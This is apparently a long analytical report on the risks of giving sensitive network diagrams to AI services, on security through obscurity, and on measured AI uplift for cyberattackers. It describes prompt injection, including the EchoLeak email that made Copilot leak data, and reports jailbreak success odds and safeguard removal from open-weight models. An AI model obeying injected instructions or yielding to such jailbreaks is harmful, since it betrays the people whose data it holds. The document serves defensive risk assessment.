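Unlike the attackers in the Binance case, an attacker using prompt injection may not need to get inside first. The attacker plants text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. This works because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. If an assistant reads incoming email as well as internal files, an outsider may be able to influence what it does with the files by sending the right email.

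In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could make Copilot send out internal information without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers, so EchoLeak is evidence that the route existed, but not an example of actual theft.

Attackers have tried prompt injection. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers sending prompts to several kinds of agent software to make the agents run commands. Sekoia, another security company, set up a decoy AI server and watched an attacker steal its credentials and then try to misuse its agent. Both cases involve agent servers that attackers could reach directly, rather than an office assistant giving away a diagram.

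Software makers have not found a complete defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Organisations can protect themselves better by limiting what the assistant can do. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that theft by this method requires an assistant that can read private data, take in text from outsiders and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the theft. For example, a county could let one assistant read network diagrams but give it no access to email or the web.

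If an organisation's assistant has all of these abilities, an attacker seems more likely to get information through prompt injection than through recall from training, though there is still little public evidence of real losses. The risk will probably grow as more offices connect assistants to their files.

### Public-records requests

Anyone can request a government body's records, so an attacker might obtain its AI conversations without hacking. Steve Zansberg's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), published by the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, describes how reporters used Washington State's records law to obtain ChatGPT conversations from two cities. The Texas Department of Transportation also released many of its employees' ChatGPT conversations. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development refused to release such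 records, citing a legal exemption for internal deliberations, and the city of Colorado Springs refused partly on the basis of a similar exemption. When Zansberg wrote, no court had published a ruling on whether public records laws cover officials' conversations with chatbots.

In guidance for federal agencies, the National Archives says that using AI does not automatically create a federal record and that no single rule suits every case (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*).

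Public bodies have clearly released prompts, but an attacker is unlikely to get a complete network diagram this way. Records laws commonly exempt security information, and a diagram that is exempt on paper should stay exempt when it appears in a chat. The weak point is the person who reviews the request. A clerk would probably recognise a diagram, but might not notice what dozens of harmless-looking questions reveal together. The best safeguard is for someone who knows the security arrangements to check the prompts before release. Deleting them early may not be lawful, since a public body generally has to keep anything that counts as a record.

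### Matching safeguards to routes

No single safeguard covers every route. In the table, "partly" means the safeguard reduces the chance of a leak or the harm a leak does.

| Route | No-training contract | Zero or short retention | Local hosting | Removing names and addresses | Tight file permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach at the provider | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Shared conversation | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
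| Training and recall | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Hijacked account or assistant | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Prompt injection | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Public-records request | No | No | No | Partly | No |

Local hosting means running an open-weight model on the organisation's own computer, using free programs such as Ollama or llama.cpp, so that no provider receives the prompt. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks most teams should host their own models only for their most sensitive work. Staff also need to check the settings, because Ollama has a cloud mode that sends prompts elsewhere. Attacks recorded by Wiz and Sekoia suggest that an organisation that leaves its own AI server open to the internet replaces the risk of a provider's mistakes with the risk of its own.

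Removing names and addresses is easy and often leaves the information almost as useful. A model can look for weak points in a network diagram just as easily if a machine is labelled "server A" instead of by its real name. A thief who found the edited diagram among millions of stolen prompts would have trouble working out whose network it showed. Removing names helps much less when the attacker has hijacked an account, since the account identifies the organisation. Removing software versions as well would hide more from a thief, but would also stop the model from spotting known flaws.

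Contracts protect customers only if the provider complies with them, which customers can rarely check. Dragos recommends that developers plant their own fake credentials in what they send and treat any use of them as a breach. It also recommends buying directly from the company that runs the model rather than through resale marketplaces. Buying directly leaves an organisation with fewer companies to trust, although the remaining one could still suffer a breach.

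### What a ban on public chatbots leaves open

A ban on public chatbots addresses the most obvious leaks, such as an employee pasting a diagram into a free account or sharing the conversation by mistake. It also keeps the diagram out of consumer training data. But if staff use their own phones instead, the employer loses even automated warnings like those that alerted DHS to the CISA uploads.

A ban does not cover AI features inside software that the office already uses. A Notion customer could have forbidden ChatGPT and still had its chats end up at Fireworks. Approved assistants remain open to hijacking and prompt injection, and prompts to them may still be public records. Contractors who hold copies of the diagram may follow different rules. A ban also does not protect anything the organisation has already published.

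Ordinary email and cloud storage carry many of the same risks. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. Thieves steal passwords to email accounts, employees share folders too widely, and public bodies release emails under records laws. An emailed diagram may stay in several inboxes for years, while a prompt sent under a zero-retention agreement should be deleted within moments. An office that emails its diagrams to contractors but forbids all use of AI on them may be banning the less risky practice.

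AI services add some risks that ordinary storage doesn't have. The provider may train a model on a customer's files, and the AI may follow instructions hidden in an email. How much risk they add depends on where the diagram already is. If a county keeps it in Microsoft's cloud, opening it with Copilot under the same business contract adds little to the danger of a breach at the provider, though it does make prompt injection possible. Pasting the diagram into a cheap chatbot that resells other companies' models could expose it to several businesses the county has never heard of.

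## How much does keeping a system's details secret protect it?

If an attacker obtained a network diagram, the harm would depend on how much the organisation had relied on keeping it secret. Specialists call this reliance "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism. Secrecy does tend to delay attackers, though. It protects best when an attacker has few chances to explore the system and can't find the same facts elsewhere.

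### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

The criticism of relying on a system's secrecy comes from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use by telegraph. The second was that the system should not need secrecy, and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He was thinking of the tables, codebooks and machines that many officers would have to carry and might lose in battle. The key, a short piece of information that the correspondents agree on, still had to stay secret. His third requirement was that they could remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked.

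The American mathematician Claude Shannon built the same idea into his theory of ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but "in the long run realistic", because the enemy will probably discover the system eventually.

Shannon also answered the objection that codebreakers often don't know which type of cipher they face. They can treat the type as one more part of the key, and it is usually a small part. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. If a codebreaker has to consider three types of cipher, each with that many keys, the number of possibilities only triples. Hiding the type therefore adds a little to the protection the key already provides.

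Both men wanted designs that would stay secure if disclosed, but neither argued that everyone should publish them, and an army can still keep such a design secret. Kerckhoffs disagreed with experts who thought a cipher needed to hold for only three or four hours because wartime orders soon go out of date. He replied that a besieged town's messages to the army coming to relieve it could matter for much longer. Once the enemy had broken one message, it could also immediately read later ones in the same key. Delay alone is also not enough to protect a water plant's layout, because the layout stays in use for a long time.

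But a county's network is harder to protect than a good cipher. It may have hundreds of machines, including some with flaws that the office hasn't found or can't afford to fix, so nobody can promise that it would stay secure if its details became public. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) draws a broader lesson from the old rules, which is that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. A network diagram is not easy to replace, because that means rebuilding the network. The office should therefore try to make the diagram less useful to a thief, for example by fixing flaws and adding barriers between machines. Until then, it has good reason to keep the diagram private.

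### First attacks and repeated attacks

Military planners have traditionally valued secrecy much more than cryptographers have. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the law professor Peter Swire tries to explain why both groups could be right, using the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may well fall in the first time, but one who escapes, or whose friends see the fall, will walk around the pit next time. The defender can restore the surprise by digging several pits or moving them between attacks. A hidden camera stays secret for longer, because an intruder can walk past it many times without learning it is there.

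Attackers can easily test firewalls, popular software and encryption again and again and share what they learn, so secrecy about how these products work tends not to last. In a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire also considers how much disclosure would help defenders, who might learn to fix a flaw or hear about a danger sooner. Combining the effects on attackers and defenders gives four cases, shown here with examples from an election office.

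| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the office's street address | Open source: well-tested code that many offices use |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the office's network diagram | Information sharing: news of a flaw that other offices also have |

Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many outside users, its details cannot be shared with only the friendly ones, and nobody can order those users to fix it. Popular software fits this description well, so NHS England's decision to hide its source code is harder to judge than a decision to hide a diagram of a county's network. The few people who can fix a county's network mostly work for the county or its contractors, so publishing the diagram would help almost nobody but attackers.

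Giving the diagram to an AI service is more like showing it to an outside consultant than publishing it, so it might bring much of the benefit of disclosure with only some of the risk. Swire also warned that government agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society, because they face no competition.

The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected in a mailing-list exchange that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary, so a first attack hardly matters. Swire answered that the program may be running on someone else's system, where the attacker doesn't have continuous access. Both points apply to the county. An attacker can buy the same model of firewall and practise on it in private, but has no copy of the county's network to practise on. A detailed diagram would partly solve that problem by letting the attacker make mistakes on an imitation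 of the network without setting off alarms.

AI could make repeated attempts much easier. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Andrew Lohn (2026) studies attackers whose attempts all differ and who learn from success and failure. Today's worms, by contrast, typically all succeed or all fail against a given target. Lohn finds that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset very large increases in the scale of attack. As a hypothetical example, if an attempt has to pass several independent barriers that each stop nine attempts in ten, adding one more such barrier would offset a tenfold rise in attempts. Hiding a system's layout would not offer the same protection, because attackers who can keep probing will eventually learn much of it.

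Swire's model ranks its factors as high or low but gives no quantities. For that reason, Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but called the model only "semi-mathematical". Later research measured one part of the problem, the disclosure of software flaws. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately to the vendor or security companies. According to the researchers' summary for the London School of Economics, they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Attacks spread faster and reached more firms after a public announcement, but the total number of attacks was about the same either way because attacks on announced flaws also ended sooner.

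For these flaws, secrecy mainly delayed the attacks. A delay is valuable if the defender uses it to prepare, as a vendor does by writing a fix. An office that hides a diagram for five years but repairs nothing gains much less.

### The RAND tests

Secrecy also achieves little if the attacker can get the information somewhere else. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies hurriedly removed maps and other data from their websites, often without much guidance. The government asked the research organisation RAND how to decide what was sensitive, and RAND answered in *Mapping the Risks* (2004). It proposed asking three questions in order:

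1. **Usefulness:** would the information help someone choose a target or plan an attack?
2. **Uniqueness:** could an attacker easily get it elsewhere, including by going to look at the site?
3. **Benefits and costs:** would restricting it improve security by enough to justify what the public would lose?

RAND's staff searched more than 5,000 federal websites and picked 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details about critical sites. Its mapping experts judged which ones looked relevant, and its targeting experts then judged how much each one would actually help an attacker. The team also looked for other sources of the same information.

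| Finding | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked potentially relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The targeting experts thought another 205 datasets had a small chance of adding to an attacker's general knowledge. These included the federal inventory of toxic chemical releases, but RAND concluded that an attacker would have better sources, many of them public. Agencies had already withdrawn or password-protected the four datasets that passed both tests.

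The gap between the first two findings matters for any office writing an AI policy. People who knew the data well, but had not yet considered what an attacker needs, marked most of it as potentially relevant. A clerk deciding what to keep out of a chatbot is in a similar position and could easily withhold a lot of harmless material.

A network diagram could still help an attacker, despite RAND's low counts. RAND studied public data and mostly physical attacks, and it relied on expert judgement rather than testing whether the data improved anyone's chances. It also found that facts that help an attacker find a target are abundant, whereas details of a site's internal layout, equipment and security perimeter are scarce. RAND recommended looking more closely at any public source that gave such details. A diagram of a county's internal network would probably pass both the usefulness and uniqueness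 tests, while the address of its election warehouse would fail the uniqueness test.

Withholding hard-to-find information may still not stop an attacker. RAND points out that attackers can adapt a plan to the information they have or choose another target. Secrecy may therefore protect a county that withholds its system diagram but do little for the country as a whole.

### Aggregation and cheap reading

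RAND judged its datasets one at a time and did not study what someone might learn by combining them. That possibility is the strongest reason to think this method misses something. A job advert might name the firewall a county uses, a council report might mention that the firewall's replacement is late, and a contractor's website might show which building it is in. An attacker who combined these details might learn where to start.

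The mosaic argument in US secrecy law is that an adversary could combine small facts into something important. The Supreme Court accepted a version of it in CIA v. Sims (1985), when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and institutions because a foreign intelligence service could combine such details. The argument's weakness is that it can justify hiding almost anything, since any fact could be the one an adversary is missing. RAND accepted that attackers might gain from combining data, but wanted officials to identify the pieces by how an attacker might specifically use them. A county that follows this advice should be able to say which facts combine and what they reveal.

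AI probably strengthens the argument, because much of the protection came from how tedious the documents were to read. A set of 300 public documents contains 44,850 possible pairs. No one would check them all by hand, but a model can quickly read all 300 and look for facts that fit together. RAND rated a fact as harder to replace if deriving it from other sources took more analysis, and AI makes that analysis easier.

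This gives an office more reason to check how a new document would combine with those already public before releasing it, but less reason to guard a fact that a model could already work out from existing documents. Cross-referencing cannot reveal a firewall rule that nobody has published or hinted at, so such details become a larger share of what secrecy can still protect.

It is uncertain how much AI strengthens the argument. MITRE's examples don't show AI reconstructing a network. A model that combines scattered facts may make mistakes, such as treating an old report as current or confusing two buildings. An office could test this by giving a model its public documents and comparing the model's description of the network with the real one. It would not have to upload anything secret, and it would learn which documents reveal the most.

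### Attackers who believe the wrong thing

An attacker without a diagram has to guess, and some of the guesses will be wrong. The Tularosa study, a controlled experiment with human attackers, gives some idea of how wrong guesses affect an attack. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the work of 123 professional red teamers, whom organisations pay to attack their networks and find weaknesses. Each spent a day trying to explore and break into a copy of the same simulated network, which had 50 real machines. For 60 of them, the researchers added 50 decoys, fake machines that answered scans like real ones but could not be broken into. The researchers also told some participants in both groups, with and without decoys, that there might be deception on the network.

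The decoys wasted a lot of the attackers' effort. When decoys were present, 52% of the commands that contained a machine's address were directed at a decoy, and participants sent about 25% less data to the real machines. Six participants who faced decoys visibly took valuable files, compared with 13 who did not face them, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

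Decoys still hindered attackers who had been warned about deception. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) reports that 25% of warned participants who faced decoys tried to use a stolen administrator account, compared with 53% of those who had neither decoys nor a warning. A warning without decoys made no significant difference to performance, although some participants in that group blamed their failures on traps that did not exist. There is therefore good evidence for decoys that produce false beliefs, but a rumour of deception alone may achieve little.

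Some of the delay came from having twice as many machines to examine. Participants also had only a day, while more than half of them normally spent a week or longer on a job, and there were no live defenders to respond to careless moves. Most importantly for the question of withholding, nobody received an accurate diagram, so the study measures how much false information hinders an attacker, which may be more or less than true information would help.

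An earlier trial, also described by Ferguson-Walter, is more relevant to the question. A team of three red teamers attacked a live research network on four occasions about six months apart. On the first occasion, the team didn't know about the decoys and aimed 83% of its exploits at them, although decoys made up only 19% of the machines on that part of the network. Before the fourth, the researchers gave the team the user guide and marketing material for the decoy system. The red teamers still found the decoys harder to spot than they expected, but they now knew what triggered an alarm and avoided detection, though they had to use slower and older methods to do so.

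Accurate information about the defences helped these attackers hide, but it did not make them faster. The evidence is weak because it comes from one team that had already made three attempts, but it suggests that a document showing which machines are decoys deserves more protection than an ordinary equipment list. Ferguson-Walter attributes much of the effect of decoys to human habits, such as blaming one's tools and repeating an attack that has already failed. AI agents may not share those habits, so the results may not apply to them.

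### Weighing a leak against an AI review

An office that wants a chatbot to check its diagram has to compare two things: the harm that a leak might do and the attacks that the review might prevent. A simple model makes the comparison explicit:

added expected loss from sharing = chance of a leak to an attacker × chance of an attack × (success with the information − success without it) × damage

The leak chance is the chance that the AI service adds to the existing risk from copies the office keeps in email or cloud storage. The part in brackets is the information effect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the diagram leaks to an attacker and a 20% chance that someone attacks the office in a given year. Suppose the diagram raises an attack's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and a successful attack costs $2 million. All the numbers in this model are invented.

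0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $200 a year

Now suppose the AI review finds some weak points, and fixing them lowers every attacker's chance of success by 1 percentage point, whether or not the attacker has the diagram. The review then saves:

0.2 × 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $4,000 a year

Sharing the diagram is clearly better on these figures. The effect of a leak is five times as large as the benefit of the review, but that benefit applies to any attack, while the diagram has only a 1% chance of leaking. Sharing would be worse only if that chance exceeded 20%, which is the review's 1 point divided by the diagram's 5 points.

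The chance of an attack and the damage it would cause both cancel out of that division. They affect how much money is at stake but not which choice is better, so an office can use the model without knowing how often attacks will happen.

Other inputs can reverse the result. The table's second case is a very revealing file sent to a careless provider. In the third, the provider is as careful as in the first, but the office could find most of the same flaws by running an open-weight model on its own computer, so the service's benefit is only the extra flaws it finds.

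| Case | Leak chance | Information effect | Cut in attack success from the review | Yearly loss from sharing | Yearly saving | Leak chance at which sharing starts to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1% | 5 points | 1 point | $200 | $4,000 | 20% |
| Revealing file, careless provider | 5% | 40 points | 1 point | $8,000 | $4,000 | 2.5% |
| Revealing file, good local model | 1% | 40 points | 0.2 points extra | $1,600 | $800 | 0.5% |

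Withholding the file from the service is the better choice in both new cases. It would also be the better choice, whatever the chance of a leak, if the office lacked the staff to fix what the review found, because the review would then save nothing.

The loss and the saving may also last for different lengths of time. If the diagram stays accurate for ten years, a single leak could do harm throughout, and the $200 in the first example becomes about $2,000. The benefit of a review may fade sooner as the office installs new software with new flaws. Even if that benefit lasted only one year, sharing would still be better in that example, but by a much smaller margin.

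The model also assumes that a leak leaves the chance of an attack unchanged, which may be wrong. An opportunistic attacker might pick this county because its diagram is the one that turned up. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time without the diagram and 25% with it, and that a leak doubles the yearly chance of an attack from 20% to 40%. The calculation has to compare the whole expected loss after a leak with the whole expected loss before it:

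0.01 × (0.4 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.20) × $2,000,000 = $1,200 a year

This is six times the original figure, and sharing would now do more harm than good if the chance of a leak exceeded about 3%. Research on software flaws gives this concern some support, since full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack. But a leak may be less dangerous than a public announcement, which reaches every attacker, because a stolen diagram may reach only one thief who never opens it.

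An office can estimate damage from its own recovery costs, and the chance of an attack from incidents at similar offices. The chance of a leak is much harder to estimate. Dragos's test showed that intruders do read prompts at some providers, but it doesn't show how often a thief would find one county's diagram among millions of stolen requests and pass it to someone who wants to attack that county. An office may have to use a plausible range for the chance of a leak and check whether its decision changes within that range.

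Researchers can directly measure how much inside information helps attackers, and they can estimate the benefit of an AI review by attacking a network before and after someone fixes the flaws the AI found. Tests of attackers without inside information are also useful because they show the most that the information could add. If an AI agent already breaks into one kind of network 90% of the time, a network diagram can raise its success rate by at most 10 percentage points. If it succeeds only 5% of the time, the diagram could help far more, or the agent might be too weak to use it.

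## How much do current models help an attacker who has no inside information?

In 2025, AI gave inexperienced attackers modest help at best. By late 2026, the strongest models could break into a well-secured simulated network by themselves, but their safeguards were switched off and no security team was responding.

### Trials with people and tests of agents

Researchers measure AI's help to attackers mainly through randomised trials and capability tests. In a randomised trial, people attempt the same hacking challenges, but only a randomly chosen group may use AI. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a large difference between their results probably comes from the AI. But recruiting and testing people takes months, and developers may release better models before the researchers publish.

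In a capability test, researchers give the challenge to an AI agent working without a human attacker. They can easily repeat the test whenever a new model appears. However, it measures only the success rate with AI, and calculating uplift also requires the success rate without it.

Both methods often use capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which a participant proves success by retrieving a hidden string. Each challenge usually tests one skill. A cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks, is closer to a real intrusion because the attacker must link many steps and recover from failures.

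How large uplift looks also depends on how it is calculated. If one person in 100 succeeds without AI and five in 100 succeed with it, the efficacy uplift is a ratio of 5. That sounds large, but AI has changed the outcome for only four people in 100. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is undefined. A difference in percentage points avoids both problems.

### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial, run from September 2025 to January 2026, in which half of the 157 participants could use AI. The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity.

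The AI group used leading chatbots of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish.

In general, AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so those results can't distinguish a useless tool from one that helps somewhat.

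An insignificant result is also weaker evidence than it may sound. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that half the participants were novices, that 39 of them had AI and 39 did not, and that about half would finish the easiest chain either way. Luck alone could then easily produce a gap of this size between the groups:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 39 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points

An observed gain of 18 points would be consistent with a true effect anywhere from slightly below zero to about 40 points. A trial of this size could therefore rule out a huge uplift for novices but not a substantial one.

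Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI taught people some basics or encouraged them to continue, rather than improving every step equally. They advise security teams to expect attackers who give up less easily. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either. The comparisons also include only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished.

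Safeguards also limited the help participants got from AI. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of them needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured roughly what a member of the public could get from a commercial chatbot in 2025, which was less than the same models could have given without safeguards.

A smaller experiment, *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues, ICLR 2026), also found that AI helps weaker attackers most. It studied "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who rely on tools that others have written. In 101 attempts at eight tasks, 38 novices used either code that a mid-2025 model had generated or only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed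 47% of the gap to the best performers.

Che and colleagues also combined the results task by task and estimated that a randomly chosen participant with the code would outperform one without it 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so this analysis was inconclusive. An attacker can also get one step further and still fail to break in. The pattern resembles the results of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial of laboratory skills in which novices with AI progressed further but were no more likely to complete the whole procedure.

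### The June 2026 retest

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the challenges from RAND's trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the model fees for all of them totaled less than $20. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process froze. Even technical participants in the trial, who had chatbots and eight hours, had rarely solved the harder challenges.

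The models were newer than the trial's chatbots, which dated from August 2025 or earlier, and the AI did the work itself. A chatbot can suggest a command, but a person then has to run it, understand the result and decide what to ask next, and a novice can go wrong at any of these steps. An agent runs the command, reads the error message and tries something else, and it can keep doing this through hours of tedious searching.

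The retest cannot separate the effect of newer models from the effect of agent tools. Researchers could do so by giving the 2025 models those tools, or by limiting the 2026 models to conversation. In AISI's tests, better models made a large difference even when every model worked as an agent.

The retest was not a randomised trial and had no group working without AI. Researchers who had already studied the challenges ran it. A real novice might fail to install the software or not notice that a process had frozen, although RAND thinks this barrier is falling quickly because chatbots can help with installation. In at least one case, an agent also used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money and made the job easier than it had been for a person starting afresh.

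The earlier trial used the same challenges, so it still allows a rough comparison. Almost nobody had completed the harder chains without AI, and the agent solved them all. The uplift on those challenges must be very large, though nobody can give an exact figure for ordinary users. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people may already be able to exploit many systems whose owners haven't installed security updates.

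### AISI's first cyber ranges

AISI built two ranges to test whether agents could carry out a longer attack. The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has access to the network needs 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could solve any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office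 part of that network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, three successes would fit a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the increase from three to six could partly be luck. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, since no model had done it before.

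More computing power also helps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance improved steadily each time the researchers multiplied the amount of text a model could process, and they saw no point at which the gains stopped. A model that fails may therefore succeed with a larger budget. A run of 100 million tokens on one of the test ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, which a criminal group could easily afford.

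AISI also estimates how long a task, in an expert's working time, a model can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At the slower rate, the length nearly triples in a year:

2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8

At the faster rate, it grows almost sixfold:

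2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure their limit. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI estimated many of the completion times without timing anyone. The exact doubling time is uncertain, but AISI found rapid growth with all the models and methods it used.

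Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating and noted that GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. That is a reasonable objection to treating one model as uniquely dangerous. But it doesn't suggest that current models give less help to an attacker without inside information, since it means that two companies had reached the same level.

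### Zero Energy and the models of late 2026

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no weak route deliberately planted for models to find, unlike its earlier ranges. It imitates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

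OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts, without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Successes on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
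|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent five months building the range, which some news coverage mistakenly compared with the model's five hours. Nobody has timed human attackers on the range, so the result shows what the models can do but does not measure uplift.

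The models had to discover how the network worked and where it was weak. AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. This matters for withholding because an agent that can study an unfamiliar network has less need for a document describing it.

A mistake in the setup made the test easier. The models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. AISI therefore treats the runs as attacks by someone who already has a foothold. A foothold is different from inside information, since an intruder can be on a network and know nothing about its layout. But the intruder no longer has to break in, which may be the hardest part of an attack. AISI plans to test the next version both from outside and from a foothold.

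Models perform well on real products, but their success is less complete. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on finding previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels, and neither model solved any at the top "Elite" level. Astra's higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that what people consider difficult is a poor guide to what is difficult for a model.

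OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra in its highest category of hacking risk, "Critical", and AISI believes its results support that rating. A model belongs in this category if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when it knows only the general goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability.

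### Safeguards and open-weight models

AISI disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public should get much less help from the released versions. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%, in tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Refusals probably stop or slow many unskilled users, as they did in the RAND trial, but determined attackers may find a way around them or use another model.

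An attacker could instead use an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot withdraw it. Researchers measure how far these models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model with similar scores and comparing release dates.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between open-weight and frontier models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed about as well as February's Opus 4.6 on single-skill tasks. On the cyber ranges, which require longer planning, it was closer to Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has few of them.

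Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models lag by 6 to 7 months. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two estimates overlap and come from different tests, so the difference does not show that open-weight models fell further behind over the summer.

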